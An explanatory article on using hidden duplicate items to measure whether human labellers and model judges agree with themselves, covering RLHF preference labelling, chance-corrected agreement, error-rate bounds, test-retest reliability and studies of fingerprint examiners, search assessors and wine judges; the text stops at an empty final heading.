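# Hidden duplicate items as a test of whether human and model graders agree with themselves

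## What is a hidden duplicate item, and what does it test?

A hidden duplicate is an item that a grader is given again later, unchanged and without notice, so that whoever runs the job can compare the two answers. A grader is any person or model that scores, labels or compares items. A human grader is called a labeller, and a language model grader is called a judge. Psychologists have long repeated test questions to see whether the results stay the same. The same check applies to the grading that AI developers use to train their models and to decide which model is better.

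### The labelling pipeline

Developers teach a language model part of its behaviour through comparisons. They collect prompts, which are users' questions or requests, and have a model write two responses to each. A labeller says which response is better, and the two responses together with this verdict form a preference pair. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, on many such pairs until it can predict the labellers' choices and score any new response. Finally, they train the language model to write responses that the reward model scores highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Model judges now do some of the comparing in place of people, in both training and evaluation.

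The reward model learns from the labels alone, so it learns labellers' mistakes as well as their preferences. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that RLHF assumes that the labeller has a preference between the responses, that the task captures it, and that pooling many labellers recovers the truth where they disagree. Researchers have worked hard on pooling but much less on whether labellers have a preference at all. Hidden duplicates help test this, since someone with a settled preference should give the same answer both times.

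### One batch of 500 pairs

Suppose a company sends one labeller 500 pairs of responses to compare. The manager picks 25 of them at random and puts a second copy of each further down the queue, with the same prompt, responses and left-right order. The labeller chooses "A" or "B" on each of the 525 screens, with no hint that any pair is a repeat. Afterwards the manager compares the labeller's two answers for each of the 25 repeated pairs.

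| | Second answer "A" | Second answer "B" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answer "A" | 12 | 3 | 15 |
| First answer "B" | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| Total | 14 | 11 | 25 |

The answers match on 12 + 8 = 20 pairs, so self-agreement is 80%. The flip rate, here the share of repeated pairs on which the verdict changed, is 20%. If one response in each pair really is better, the labeller got exactly one of the two answers wrong on each of the five flipped pairs, but the manager cannot tell which one. The labeller may also have made the same mistake twice on some of the 20 matching pairs. Estimating the whole batch's error rate from these counts requires some algebra, a few assumptions and a fair sample. Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, ask that the items in a reliability check be drawn at random from the data in question. If the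 manager had repeated only the 25 hardest pairs, the 80% would describe only hard pairs.

The test also needs a rule for what counts as the same answer. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants saw a query with two responses side by side and chose among five answers, from "A much better" through "about the same" to "B much better". Ten of them judged the same pairs again three days later without seeing their earlier choices. The researchers counted an agreement whenever a participant preferred the same response both times, however strongly. A move from "A much better" to "A slightly better" was therefore not a flip, though a stricter rule would count it as one.

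### Kinds of planted item

An exact duplicate holds everything fixed except the time and whatever the grader has read in between, so the item cannot be the reason for a changed answer. Ghafouri and colleagues found examples in PRISM, a dataset of human scores for chatbot replies in which some people had rated an identical exchange more than once. One person scored a bare "Hello" and its stock friendly reply at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions, covering nearly the whole scale. They call this a non-attitude, meaning that the person had no opinion and gave a number because the form required one. Another person gave 47 and then 1 to a reply that merely repeated the prompt, which they attribute to careless reading. Both people changed their answers, and only the content of the exchanges suggests that the causes differ.

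A near-duplicate changes something that should not affect the correct answer, such as the wording of the prompt. A grader who grades exact copies consistently but reworded ones inconsistently is probably reacting to the wording. The weakness of this test is that someone has to decide beforehand that two wordings mean the same thing, and graders may reasonably disagree with that decision.

An order-swapped pair shows the grader the same two responses in opposite positions. A consistent grader who chose "A" the first time will now choose "B", because the preferred response has moved. This is the usual check for position bias, a tendency to prefer the response in a particular place. But a grader who prefers a different response after the swap may just be inconsistent, since an inconsistent grader sometimes changes preference even when the order stays the same. The rate of such changes on exact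 duplicates from the same batch provides a baseline for comparison.

A gold item has a correct answer that the manager already knows, so it can expose an error directly. A check can also work when the manager knows only how a score should change. In *Audio-Based Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Machine Translation Quality* (2025), about a fifth of each crowd worker's task consisted of exact repeats and copies in which the researchers had replaced words at random. Nobody knew the right score for any translation, but an attentive worker should give the damaged copy a lower score and the repeat about the same score as before. The researchers compared each worker's score changes on the two kinds of item to judge whether the worker was reliable. They also reviewed the average differences themselves, rather than relying only on the statistical test, before accepting or rejecting anyone's work.

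Planted gold items tend to be easy, so a grader can pass them and still be inconsistent on the rest. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, had eight people rate how similar two chatbot responses were on a five-point scale, first overall and then, a day later, for meaning and for form. Each person rated 41 or 42 items per round. Three of these repeated an earlier pair with the responses swapped, at least 12 items after the original. Two more were "catch" pairs that showed the same response twice, so the only sensible rating was 5. The raters gave a 5 in 46 of 48 catch judgments, but they matched their own earlier rating in only 53 of 72 repeats. Every change was a single point, which suggests that the raters were careful, yet about a quarter of their repeat ratings differed from the originals.

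### Why repeat an item that nobody can mark?

Gold items, which have known answers, are better evidence than hidden duplicates where they exist. But *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) points out that a team with the true answer to every item would not need labellers. Teams often get experts to answer a subset, and researchers interviewed for the paper warned that an unrepresentative subset will keep missing the same problems. No expert can supply the answer to a question like "which of these replies would you rather receive?"

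A duplicate needs no answer key, because the grader's second answer is compared with the first. It is also copied from the batch, so it is no easier than the other items and does not look like a test. In the invented batch, duplicates add 5% to the work. Ghafouri and colleagues think that even small repeated subsets give a useful signal, though how small they can be is an open question.

Few teams repeat items with the same annotator. Harvey and colleagues cite a count of more than 80,000 papers in the ACL Anthology, a computational linguistics archive, of which 56 report doing so. One researcher they interviewed about the practice was not aware that it had ever been done.

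There are reasonable objections to hidden duplicates. In *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity*, Amidei (2020) points to the extra time and money they take, and to Krippendorff's worry that a longer job makes graders more tired and careless. If so, the duplicates partly measure a problem they helped to cause. Amidei suggests looking for circular preferences instead. A grader who prefers the first sentence to the second, the second to the third and the third to the first has been inconsistent without seeing any pair twice. But when ties are not allowed, six of the eight possible patterns contain no circle, so a grader clicking at random will usually go undetected. Amidei therefore considers the method unsuitable for plain A-or-B choices, like those in the batch above.

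### Stability, reproducibility and accuracy

Self-agreement is easily mistaken for something stronger. Krippendorff, in *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*, a guide to checking the work of people who code documents, distinguishes three properties:

- Stability is the ability of one coder to code the same documents again with the same result. Self-agreement on duplicates measures it.
- Reproducibility, or replicability, is the ability of different coders, working independently from the same instructions, to arrive at the same result. Inter-rater agreement measures it.
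- Accuracy is the match between the coding and a trusted standard. Performance on gold items measures it, for those items.

Krippendorff treats stability (whether a coder agrees with themselves over time) as the weakest evidence of reliability, and accuracy (whether coders match a trusted standard) as the strongest. Trusted standards are rare, so he prefers reproducibility, which is agreement between coders. Differences between coders and inconsistency within each coder both lower this agreement, so a high score is evidence against both.

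That makes sense for coding documents, where one trained coder should be as good as another, but less sense for preference labels. Two labellers who want different things from a chatbot will disagree for good reason, and the inter-rater figure combines their difference in taste with noise. Repeated items separate the two, and Harvey and colleagues suggest, following earlier work, that in subjective tasks repeats may be the better guide to which labels are good.

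In the ratings that Qiu and colleagues collected, two people who rated the same pair for meaning came within one point of each other 81.5% of the time. When one person rated a pair for meaning twice, the two ratings were always within one point. There were only 24 such repeats, but much of the disagreement seems to have come from differences between people, and rather little from individuals being inconsistent.

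High self-agreement doesn't show what a grader is measuring. Ghafouri and colleagues note that a labeller who takes "helpful" to mean informative and one who takes it to mean emotionally supportive can both pass consistency checks. Agreement between graders doesn't settle this either, because a whole team can misread an instruction in the same way. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on measuring AI systems, gives the example of a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high, so its readings are consistent but wrong.

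### Allowing for luck

Two sets of random answers will match some of the time. Cohen's kappa, a common form of chance-corrected agreement, takes this into account:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of items on which the answers match, and pₑ is the share that would match by chance if each set of answers kept its own frequencies but was unrelated to the items. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In a repeat test, the two sets come from one grader on two occasions. The labeller in the invented batch chose "A" 60% of the time at first and 56% on the repeats, so chance would give 0.60 × 0.56 + 0.40 × 0.44 = 0.512. Kappa is (0.80 − 0.512) / (1 − 0.512), or about 0.59.

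Correcting for chance matters most when one label dominates. In *Rating Roulette*, a study of how consistent model judges are, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) calculate the agreement expected by chance when one of two labels appears 95% of the time as 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905. Suppose a judge screens 200 answers for harmful content twice, flagging ten answers on the first pass and ten entirely different ones on the second. Its verdicts still match on the 180 answers it never flagged, so raw agreement is 90%. Kappa is (0.90 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about −0.05, which means the judge agreed with itself slightly less than expected by chance.

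Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of the observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. Haldar and Hockenmaier use it for judges because it handles any number of graders or repeat runs, numerical scales as well as categories, and missing answers. *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) gives a small example in which two observers agree on six of ten items but alpha is only 0.095, because most of their answers are zeros and they would often agree by chance.

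Neither coefficient deals with a steady bias. Suppose a labeller presses "A" on all 525 screens of the invented batch without reading any. All 25 repeats match, so self-agreement is 100% and the flip rate is zero. Kappa is undefined, since pₒ and pₑ are both 1 and the formula divides zero by zero. Alpha is undefined too, which is easy to miss. *ReCal error log entry #1* (2008), a note on a program that calculates these coefficients, at first gave alpha as 1 in this situation, and a 2009 correction changed that to undefined. A single stray "B" among the first answers to the 25 repeated items would make kappa exactly 0. Swapping the responses would also expose the labeller, because "A" would then mean the opposite choice. But a manager who looked only at self-agreement on exact duplicates would rank this labeller above the one who read every pair and matched on 20 of the 25.

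## How much can be calculated from repeated answers?

The five flips in the invented batch show how much the labels vary by chance, which limits how many of the 500 labels can be right. The manager can't use the flips to calculate what share of the labels is wrong, because some items will have received the same wrong label both times.

### From a flip rate to an error rate

Suppose the grader has a usual answer to each item, the one they would give most often if they could judge it afresh many times. Each time the item appears, they give the other answer with probability e, which is at most 0.5 because otherwise the other answer would be the usual one. Assume too that e is the same for every item and that departures from the usual answer are independent of each other.

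With two possible answers, the verdicts match if the grader gives the usual answer both times, which has probability (1 − e)², or departs both times, which has probability e². Self-agreement, A, is the sum of the two:

A = (1 − e)² + e² = 1 − 2e(1 − e)

Solving for e gives:

e = (1 − √(2A − 1)) / 2

At a self-agreement of 68%, a rate researchers have measured among human labellers, 2A − 1 is 0.36, its square root is 0.6, and e is 0.20. The grader flips on 32% of repeats but departs from their usual answer on only 20% of showings, because a departure on just one of the two showings causes a flip. For the invented batch, where A is 0.80, e is about 11%. Halving the 20% flip rate would give 10%, because that misses the roughly 1% of pairs on which both answers departed and therefore matched.

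Smith and Stephenson apply the same arithmetic to the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults, in *An Analysis of Test/Retest Experiments*. If two independent sources of error each switch 10% of yes-or-no answers, 18% end up wrong rather than 20%, because some answers are switched twice and end up correct. Psychologists who study risky choices have a more flexible version, described in *Individual true and error model*. In it, people hold a set of true preferences at any moment but may answer against them, with a separate error probability for each choice.

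The formula has no solution when A is below 0.5. Under these assumptions true self-agreement can't be that low, but the agreement observed in a small sample can be. For example, a grader who tosses a coin on every item will match their earlier answers on nine or fewer of 20 repeats about 41% of the time. When A is below 0.5, the sensible estimate of e is 0.5.

### What this says about accuracy

A grader's usual answer may itself be wrong. If it is right on a share c of the items, then:

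accuracy = c(1 − e) + (1 − c)e

When e is 0.20, accuracy is 80% if every usual answer is right and 20% if every one is wrong. A self-agreement of 68% is therefore compatible with any accuracy from 20% to 80%. Suppose a labeller reads nothing and presses "A" on a random 80% of screens. Their two answers are both "A" on 64% of repeats and both "B" on 4%, so self-agreement is again 68%. If "A" is the right answer half the time, half of this labeller's verdicts are wrong.

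The ceiling holds even if e varies from item to item. Let p be the grader's probability of answering a particular item correctly. The two answers match with probability 1 − 2p(1 − p), so 2A − 1 is the average of (2p − 1)² over all items. Accuracy is the average of p, or one half plus half the average of (2p − 1). An average can't exceed the square root of the average of the squares, so accuracy is at most ½ + ½√(2A − 1), which equals 1 − e when e is calculated from the overall self-agreement.

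The manager can use this to check a vendor's accuracy claim. A grader who is right 90% of the time must, in the long run, match their own earlier verdict on at least 82% of independent repeats. If a vendor advertises 90% accuracy but its grader matches its earlier verdicts on only 75% of a large set of hidden duplicates, the advertised figure can't be right for those items.

### Two different graders with the same self-agreement

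Priya and Tom are two hypothetical graders. Priya has a usual answer to every item and departs from it 20% of the time. Tom is certain about 36% of the items and always answers them the same way, but he tosses a coin on the other 64%. His two answers match on all the certain items and half of the rest, so his self-agreement is 0.36 + 0.32 = 68%, the same as Priya's.

Showing each item a third time doesn't help distinguish Priya from Tom. Priya gives the same answer all three times on 0.8³ + 0.2³ = 52% of items, and Tom does so on 0.36 + 0.64 × 0.25 = 52%. Three answers to a two-option question are either unanimous or split two to one, and a two-to-one split always contains one matching pair out of three. Graders with the same self-agreement, A, therefore have the same unanimity rate, (3A − 1)/2.

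Four answers can also split two against two, and here the graders differ:

| Pattern over four showings | Priya | Tom |
|---|---|---|
| All four the same | 41% | 44% |
| Three against one | 44% | 32% |
| Two against two | 15% | 24% |

The differences are so small that reliably telling the two apart would take well over a hundred items, each shown four times. Few labelling managers would pay for that, though researchers sometimes do. In *Dominance and transitivity* (Birnbaum, 2023), 220 people judged each choice problem four times, which allowed a model with two error terms per problem.

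Whether repeated judgments improve accuracy depends on the grader. If Priya judges each item three times and the majority verdict counts, her departure rate falls from 20% to about 10%, and the ceiling on her accuracy rises from 80% to 90%. Repetition doesn't help Tom, because he guesses at random on the items he is unsure of, and the majority of three random guesses is also random. His accuracy can't exceed 68% however often he sees the items. The manager would do better to find the items Tom is unsure of and send them to someone else.

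When items differ, as Tom's do, the formula underestimates the average departure rate. It gives 20% for Tom, whose average is 32% (half of 64%). In general, the formula gives the lowest average departure rate that fits the data, and the flip rate is the highest. A grader who flips on 32% of independent repeats therefore departs from their usual answers between 20% and 32% of the time.

### Numerical scores

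Graders who score responses out of 100 seldom give exactly the same number twice, so analysts usually calculate the correlation between the first and second scores. This is the test-retest correlation. Classical test theory, the standard account of error in psychological testing, treats each score as a settled value plus noise that differs from one showing to the next. If the noise is independent and equally large both times, then:

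test-retest correlation = variance of settled values / (variance of settled values + variance of noise)

Suppose a labeller's settled scores for a batch of replies have a variance of 300 and the noise in each score has a variance of 100. The correlation between two rounds of scoring is then 300/(300 + 100) = 0.75. The noise has a standard deviation of 10 points, so the gap between two scores for the same reply has a standard deviation of about 14 points.

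The same labeller would have a lower correlation on a batch of similar replies. If the settled scores had a variance of only 100, the correlation would be 0.50, even with the same noise. A uniform shift also does not affect the correlation, which would stay the same if the labeller added 15 points to every score the second time. It therefore helps to report the noise and the average change in points as well.

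Noise in the scores also weakens their correlation with anything else. To estimate how strongly two graders' settled scores are related, analysts divide the correlation they observe by the square root of the product of the two test-retest correlations:

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(r₁ × r₂)

The correction for attenuation estimates how strongly two graders' scores would correlate if each grader were perfectly consistent. It divides their observed correlation by the square root of the product of their test-retest correlations. Suppose a labeller has a test-retest correlation of 0.75, a model judge has one of 0.90, and their scores correlate at 0.60. The square root of 0.75 × 0.90 is about 0.82, so the corrected correlation is 0.60/0.82, or 0.73. The 0.82 is also the highest correlation these two graders could be expected to reach, even if their scores averaged over many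 repeats agreed perfectly. Anyone who replaces the labeller with the judge still gets scores that correlate with the labeller's at 0.60, because the correction doesn't make either grader more consistent. If the repeats understate how reliable the graders are, the corrected correlation will be too high and can even exceed 1.

Averaging several scores reduces the noise. The Spearman-Brown formula predicts the reliability of an average of k scores when a single score has reliability r:

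reliability of the average = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

If a single score has a reliability of r = 0.75, the average of two scores has a reliability of 0.86 and the average of three has 0.90. Averaging three independent scores cuts the noise variance to a third, from 100 to about 33. The variance from real differences between items stays at 300, so the reliability is 300/333, or 0.90.

If all three scores come from one labeller, however, the average approaches that labeller's own view, including any quirks. In Stanford AIMS Lab's formula for planning an evaluation, error from graders treating particular models differently shrinks only as the number of graders grows, so repeated scoring by the same person does not reduce it.

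### Lasting change or momentary noise

A labeller may also change their mind permanently. After reading 300 replies, they may have come to dislike flattery and now score it lower every time. Two answers to the same item aren't enough to distinguish such a change from noise. In an example from Smith and Stephenson, 10% of people truly change their answer between two interviews, and each interview records 10% of answers wrongly. The recorded answer then changes for 24.4% of people. Treating all of that change as noise would give an error rate of 14% instead of 10%.

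The sociologist David Heise published a way round this in 1969, using three occasions. Let R be the reliability of the scores on any one occasion, and s₁₂ and s₂₃ the correlations between the settled values on successive occasions. Noise lowers every observed correlation by the same factor, R, while lasting change accumulates:

r₁₂ = R × s₁₂

r₂₃ = R × s₂₃

r₁₃ = R × s₁₂ × s₂₃

Multiplying the first two equations and dividing by the third gives the reliability, R = r₁₂ × r₂₃ / r₁₃. If successive scores correlate at 0.72 and the first and third at 0.648, reliability is 0.5184/0.648 = 0.80, and the settled values correlate at 0.90 from one occasion to the next. If the first and third scores had also correlated at 0.72, reliability would be 0.72 and the settled values would not have changed. With only two occasions, these cases can't be told apart, because both give a correlation of 0.72.

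The method assumes that reliability stays constant and that errors on different occasions are unrelated. It also assumes that someone's third position depends on their second and not separately on their first. Hout and Hastings (2012), in *Reliability and Stability Estimates for the GSS Core Items*, applied it to 265 items from the General Social Survey, whose interviewers questioned the same people in 2006, 2008 and 2010. Median reliability was 0.918 for facts and 0.658 for attitudes. But five estimates were near 1.1 and one was 10.0, although reliability cannot exceed 1. Hout and Hastings suspect that the recession distorted the estimates for some employment items, since people out of work in 2008 were probably more likely to have a job by 2010 if they had also had one in 2006.

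Such results are a known hazard. *Stability of three-wave simplex estimates of reliability* warns that these estimates can vary widely from sample to sample, especially when settled values change a lot, and that small departures from the assumed pattern of change can bias them badly. The method also works poorly when settled values hardly change. In the 1970s, the survey's interviewers questioned some people three times within about three months. Smith and Stephenson found that for 32 variables the average correlation was 0.786 between the first and second interviews and 0.783 between the first and third. For half of the variables, the correlation was higher over the longer gap, so the formula gives a stability above 1, which is impossible. A week-long labelling job probably involves even less lasting change, unless the instructions are revised partway through, so showing an item twice will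 usually be enough.

What counts as noise also depends on what the researcher wants to measure. Hargens, Reskin and Allison (1976), in *Problems in Estimating Measurement Error From Panel Data*, used a citation index to count the articles that 240 chemists published in each of four years. A model like Heise's fitted the counts very well and put their reliability at about 0.64. That would mean over a third of the variation came from clerical mistakes, which they found hard to believe. They preferred a model in which each chemist had a fairly stable tendency to publish, and the number of articles in a given year also depended on chance. Under that model, the index measured the articles published that year with a reliability of 0.94, and the underlying tendency with a reliability of 0.64. A rival model fitted the data exactly as well, so they had to choose on plausibility. Similarly, a labeller's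 score may accurately record what they thought of a reply that morning but be a poor guide to what they usually think.

Researchers can also ask people why their answers changed. For some questions in 1972 and 1973, interviewers told respondents about the mismatch and recorded their explanation. Changed circumstances or opinions accounted for almost half of the disagreements, and errors and guesses by respondents or survey staff for about two-fifths. But some respondents reported a real change in things that could not have changed, such as where they lived at 16.

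### How many duplicates are enough?

The 25 duplicates in the invented batch are too few to measure one labeller's self-agreement precisely. With 20 matches, the 95% confidence interval for self-agreement runs from about 61% to 91%, which corresponds to an e from 5% to 27%. Estimating a self-agreement of 80% to within five points takes about 250 duplicates. A manager could get that many by giving five each to 50 labellers, but the result would apply only to the team as a whole.

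Spotting a guesser takes fewer duplicates, because guessers match their own earlier answers much less often than careful graders do. Suppose careful graders match on 90% of repeats and guessers on 50%. If the manager gives everyone 20 duplicates and flags anyone with 14 or fewer matches, the rule flags a careful grader about 1% of the time and misses a guesser about 2% of the time.

How much the manager can trust a flag also depends on how common guessing is. If 50 of 1,000 graders are guessing, the rule flags about 49 of them and about 11 of the 950 careful graders, so about 82% of those flagged are guessers. If only 10 of the 1,000 are guessing, the rule still flags about 11 careful graders, who then make up more than half of those flagged.

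The table applies the same 70% cut-off to different numbers of duplicates, with 5% of graders guessing:

| Duplicates per grader | Flag at or below | Careful graders flagged | Guessers missed | Guessers among those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 matches | 7% | 5% | 41% |
| 20 | 14 matches | 1% | 2% | 82% |
| 40 | 28 matches | 0.04% | 0.3% | 99% |

These figures depend heavily on careful graders matching 90% of the time. With 20 duplicates, the rule would flag about a fifth of graders whose true self-agreement is 80%, and about two-thirds of those at 68%. On a hard task, most honest graders could have self-agreement this low. The rule can also miss people who guess unevenly. A grader who presses "A" on 80% of screens without reading anything has a self-agreement of 68%, so about a third of such graders would pass. Their kappa, which adjusts for how often a grader uses each answer,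 would be close to zero.

### Assumptions that fail in practice

All of these calculations assume that the second answer is a fresh attempt, but a grader who recognises an item may repeat their earlier answer. Suppose a grader with an e of 20% remembers a quarter of the duplicates and copies the earlier answers. Self-agreement rises from 68% to 76%, and the formula gives an e of 14%. The ceiling on accuracy rises from 80% to 86%, although the labels are no better. The flagging rule is affected more. If guessers remember a quarter of their repeats, the rule misses about 18% of guessers instead of 2%.

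A grader can also repeat an error without remembering the item. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, divide labelling error into the difficulty of the item, the lasting tendencies of the annotator, and passing conditions such as tiredness or distraction. In their invented example, an annotator who lacks medical knowledge twice marks as false a true claim that vitamin D deficiency can raise the risk of fractures. The same annotator correctly marks "Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth" as true and later marks it as false. A duplicate test would detect only the Venus error. Smith and Stephenson object to defining reliability as consistency, as some textbooks do, because the definition works only if errors are random.

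Equal difficulty is the least realistic of the assumptions. Some comparisons are obvious and others are nearly tied. In the Bradley-Terry model, which is widely used for preference data, a grader's choice becomes less predictable as the two responses get closer in quality. Chew and colleagues applied their own model to a dataset in which several people had judged how pairs of sentences relate, and found evidence that item difficulty contributed to the errors.

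The accuracy ceiling still holds when items differ in difficulty, as Tom's case shows, but comparisons between graders may not. A careful grader might give matching answers on 95% of easy pairs and 65% of hard ones. If all 20 of their duplicates were hard, the rule would flag that grader about three times in four. It would almost never flag a colleague with the same match rates whose 20 duplicates were all easy. Giving everyone the same duplicates, or at least the same mix of easy and hard ones, removes this source of unfairness.

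## What does psychological testing teach about spacing and hiding the repeats?

A repeated item measures consistency properly only if the second answer is independent of the first. Psychologists try to achieve this by choosing how long to wait between two tests. If the wait is too short, people remember and copy their earlier answers, which makes the test look more reliable than it is. The test looks less reliable than it is if the wait is so long that people's views or circumstances change.

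### How long to wait

Many psychologists wait about two weeks before repeating a test. *Test-retest reliability of the HEXACO-100* (Henry, Thielmann and colleagues, 2022) reports on 416 people who completed a 100-statement personality questionnaire twice, about 13 days apart. The median correlation between the first and second answers to a single statement was 0.65. For scores on the six broad traits, each an average over 16 statements, the median was 0.88.

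They chose two weeks mainly to match earlier studies, and found little theoretical reason to prefer it to one week or eight. Other fields haven't settled on an interval either. *Test-retest reliability of Common Mental Disorders Questionnaire (CMDQ)* notes that some researchers argue for one to three days and others for more than 14 days.

The length of the gap seems to matter less than this disagreement suggests. In earlier work that Henry and colleagues cite, the median correlation for single personality statements fell from 0.70 after one day to 0.63 after four weeks. Another study, using a longer version of their questionnaire, found an average of 0.56 after seven months. In *Exploring the Construct of Relational Values*, three different groups retook a questionnaire about attitudes to nature after two hours, five days or three months, and the three-month group had the highest correlation.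 That may be chance, since the groups were different, but it gives no sign that memory raised the two-hour figure.

Even if the correlation between the two sets of answers clearly fell as the gap grew, the reason would be hard to identify, because fading memories and changing views both lower it. Asking people whether they remember their earlier answers can partly solve this. In *Cultural translation of the constipation assessment*, researchers retested 30 patients after two weeks and asked them this question. It identifies people who know they remember, but an earlier answer may also influence someone who can't recall giving it.

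### Repeats in one sitting

Researchers who study moods can't wait two weeks to repeat a question, because the mood will have changed. Dejonckheere, Demeyer and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing the reliability of single-item momentary affective measurements in experience sampling*, repeated one randomly chosen question within the same short survey. They also sent a second survey shortly after the first and used the differences between the answers to estimate how much answers would differ with no gap. The error in people's ratings was almost a tenth of the scale and made up about 27% of the variation in their answers.

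Personality researchers have used longer sessions. Wood, Lowman and colleagues, in *Using Retest-Adjusted Correlations as Indicators of the Semantic Similarity of Items*, describe a 2017 design in which online participants completed one of three questionnaires, spent about 12 minutes answering 138 other questions about personality and work, and then completed the same questionnaire again. For the two questionnaires with 60 items, the two copies of each question were about 200 items apart on average.

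Some evidence suggests that repeats this close together are useful. *Estimating the Reliability of Emotion Measures over Very Short Intervals* (Lowman, Wood and Harms, 2018) compared them with factor analysis, which estimates an item's reliability from its correlations with other items. The estimates from repeats were more strongly related to other signs of a good item than those from factor analysis. But this doesn't rule out an effect of memory. If memory raised the correlation between repeats by a similar amount for every item, the best items would still rank highest, but all of them would look more reliable than they were.

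Repeating a question immediately is a bad idea. Wood and colleagues expect that participants would find it obnoxious and that many would remember their first rating or still be able to see it.

### No opinion, or a bad question?

If many people answer differently after a gap long enough to forget their first answers, it can be hard to tell whether they changed their minds. The political scientist Philip Converse faced this problem with a survey that questioned the same Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On several issues, people's answers in one interview were only weakly related to their answers in the next. But the correlation was about as high over four years as over two. If people had been gradually changing their minds, it should have kept falling.

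In 1964 Converse proposed that many people who changed their answers had no opinion to change. One question asked whether the government should leave electric power and housing to private business. The answers fitted a model in which some people held a fixed opinion and everyone else answered as if tossing a coin. Converse called these coin-toss answers non-attitudes. Ghafouri and colleagues explain that people without an opinion may answer anyway to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Offering "I don't know" as an option can dramatically change the distribution of answers.

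The main reply, which the political scientist Christopher Achen developed in the 1970s, is that the questions were at fault. People with firm opinions will still answer a vague question inconsistently if they read it differently each time. In Converse's account, some people answer at random, as Tom does on the items he is unsure of, whereas in Achen's, everyone has a usual answer but sometimes departs from it, as Priya does. Tom and Priya had the same self-agreement, so low self-agreement can't show which account is right.

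Ghafouri and colleagues also describe an account between these two. People may have no fixed opinion but hold many relevant considerations, and answer sincerely according to whichever come to mind. Someone asked about public housing might think of their taxes in one interview and of a homeless relative in the next.

Henry and colleagues' results give the critics some support. The same people answered every statement, with the same gap between answers, yet the correlations for single statements ranged from 0.39 to 0.84. The most reliable statement was "I find it boring to discuss philosophy", and the least reliable was about pretending to like someone to get favours. Henry and colleagues suspect that people imagined a different person or favour each time, but did not test this. Statements that drew a narrower range of answers tended to have lower correlations. This may also explain the low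 correlations, because a narrow range lowers a correlation even if people are no less consistent.

The distinction matters because people with no opinion need a way to say so, while a vague question needs rewriting. If many people change their answers to the same few items, the items are probably the problem. If a few people change their answers to many items, those people are more likely to be the problem.

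### Experts who judged the same thing twice

Fingerprint examiners compare a print from a crime scene with one from a known person and decide that the two came from the same finger, that they came from different fingers, or that the comparison is inconclusive. Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2012), in *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*, had 72 examiners each rejudge 25 pairs they had first judged about seven months earlier. The examiners did not know they had seen the pairs before, and the software did not let them return to earlier decisions.

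Examiners repeated 89% of their correct decisions that two prints came from the same finger and 91% of their correct decisions that they came from different fingers. Most of the changes were to or from "inconclusive" or a similar verdict, which suggests that the examiners were often unsure whether they had enough evidence.

The inconsistency was concentrated in pairs that examiners had originally disagreed on. The researchers retested examiners on whether they declared a match for 389 pairs of prints from the same finger. At least one examiner changed their decision on only two of the 257 pairs where all the examiners had originally agreed, but on 44 of the other 132, or a third. Examiners could also tell which decisions they were less likely to repeat. They repeated 92% of their match decisions on comparisons they had rated as medium or easier, but only 69% on those they had rated as difficult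 or very difficult.

Before making a comparison, examiners in this study decided whether the crime-scene print was clear enough to identify someone. They made the same decision on 92.2% of the prints that appeared twice in the original test, typically about a week apart, and on 89.7% of those repeated after seven months. Most of the inconsistency seen at seven months was therefore already present after about a week.

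Ulery and colleagues deliberately retested 226 comparisons in which the examiner had wrongly ruled out a match. The same examiner repeated the mistake in 68 of them (30%). They estimate that a different examiner would have made the same mistake 19% of the time. Retesting the same examiner would therefore have caught most of these errors, but using a second examiner would have caught more.

The gap seems to have mattered more for people who judge search results. Scholer, Turpin and Sanderson (2011), in *Quantifying Test Collection Quality Based on the Consistency of Relevance Judgements*, studied assessors who decided whether documents were relevant to a topic for TREC, a long-running series of search engine evaluations. Nobody had planted repeats, but the collections happened to contain copies, such as mirrored web pages and reissued news stories. Some copies had small differences, so the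 repeats were a mixture of exact and near-duplicates.

When assessors had two possible verdicts, they contradicted themselves on 15% to 19% of the duplicate pairs, depending on the collection. In one collection with three grades of relevance, the figure was 24%. These rates exclude pairs in which the assessor marked both copies irrelevant. Including these consistent pairs would lower the rates.

In all five collections, copies that received conflicting verdicts were further apart than copies that received the same verdict, though the difference was statistically significant in only three. In the collection with the most duplicates, an average of 213 documents separated the conflicting copies, compared with 131 for the consistent ones. Assessors were also more consistent when they had seen similar documents in between, which may have reminded them of their earlier verdict. They also tended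 to give a document the same verdict as the one just before it, even when this contradicted their verdict on an earlier copy.

Scholer and colleagues also examined a procedure in which assessors ran their own searches and judged the ranked results. On one set of topics, this cut the share of inconsistent duplicates from 16% to 8%. The researchers conclude that the method is potentially more accurate, but they point out that ranked results tend to place similar documents close together. The assessors may therefore have remembered more of their earlier verdicts, so a low flip rate on closely spaced repeats isn't good evidence of better judgment.

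Wine judges did much worse. Hodgson (2008), in *An Examination of Judge Reliability at a major U.S. Wine Competition*, tested between 65 and 70 judges a year from 2005 to 2008. Each panel of four judges tasted 30 wines, including three samples from the same bottle. Only about 10% of judges kept their scores for the identical samples within one medal group. Another 10% sometimes gave the same wine scores ranging from bronze to gold. Judges were more consistent about wines they disliked than about wines they liked.

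A judge has more chances to be inconsistent with three samples than with two, so these figures aren't directly comparable with those for fingerprint examiners. The other wines may also have affected how each sample tasted. That would partly excuse the judges, but a medal is still a poor guide to a wine if it depends on which wine the judge tasted just before.

### Catching careless answers

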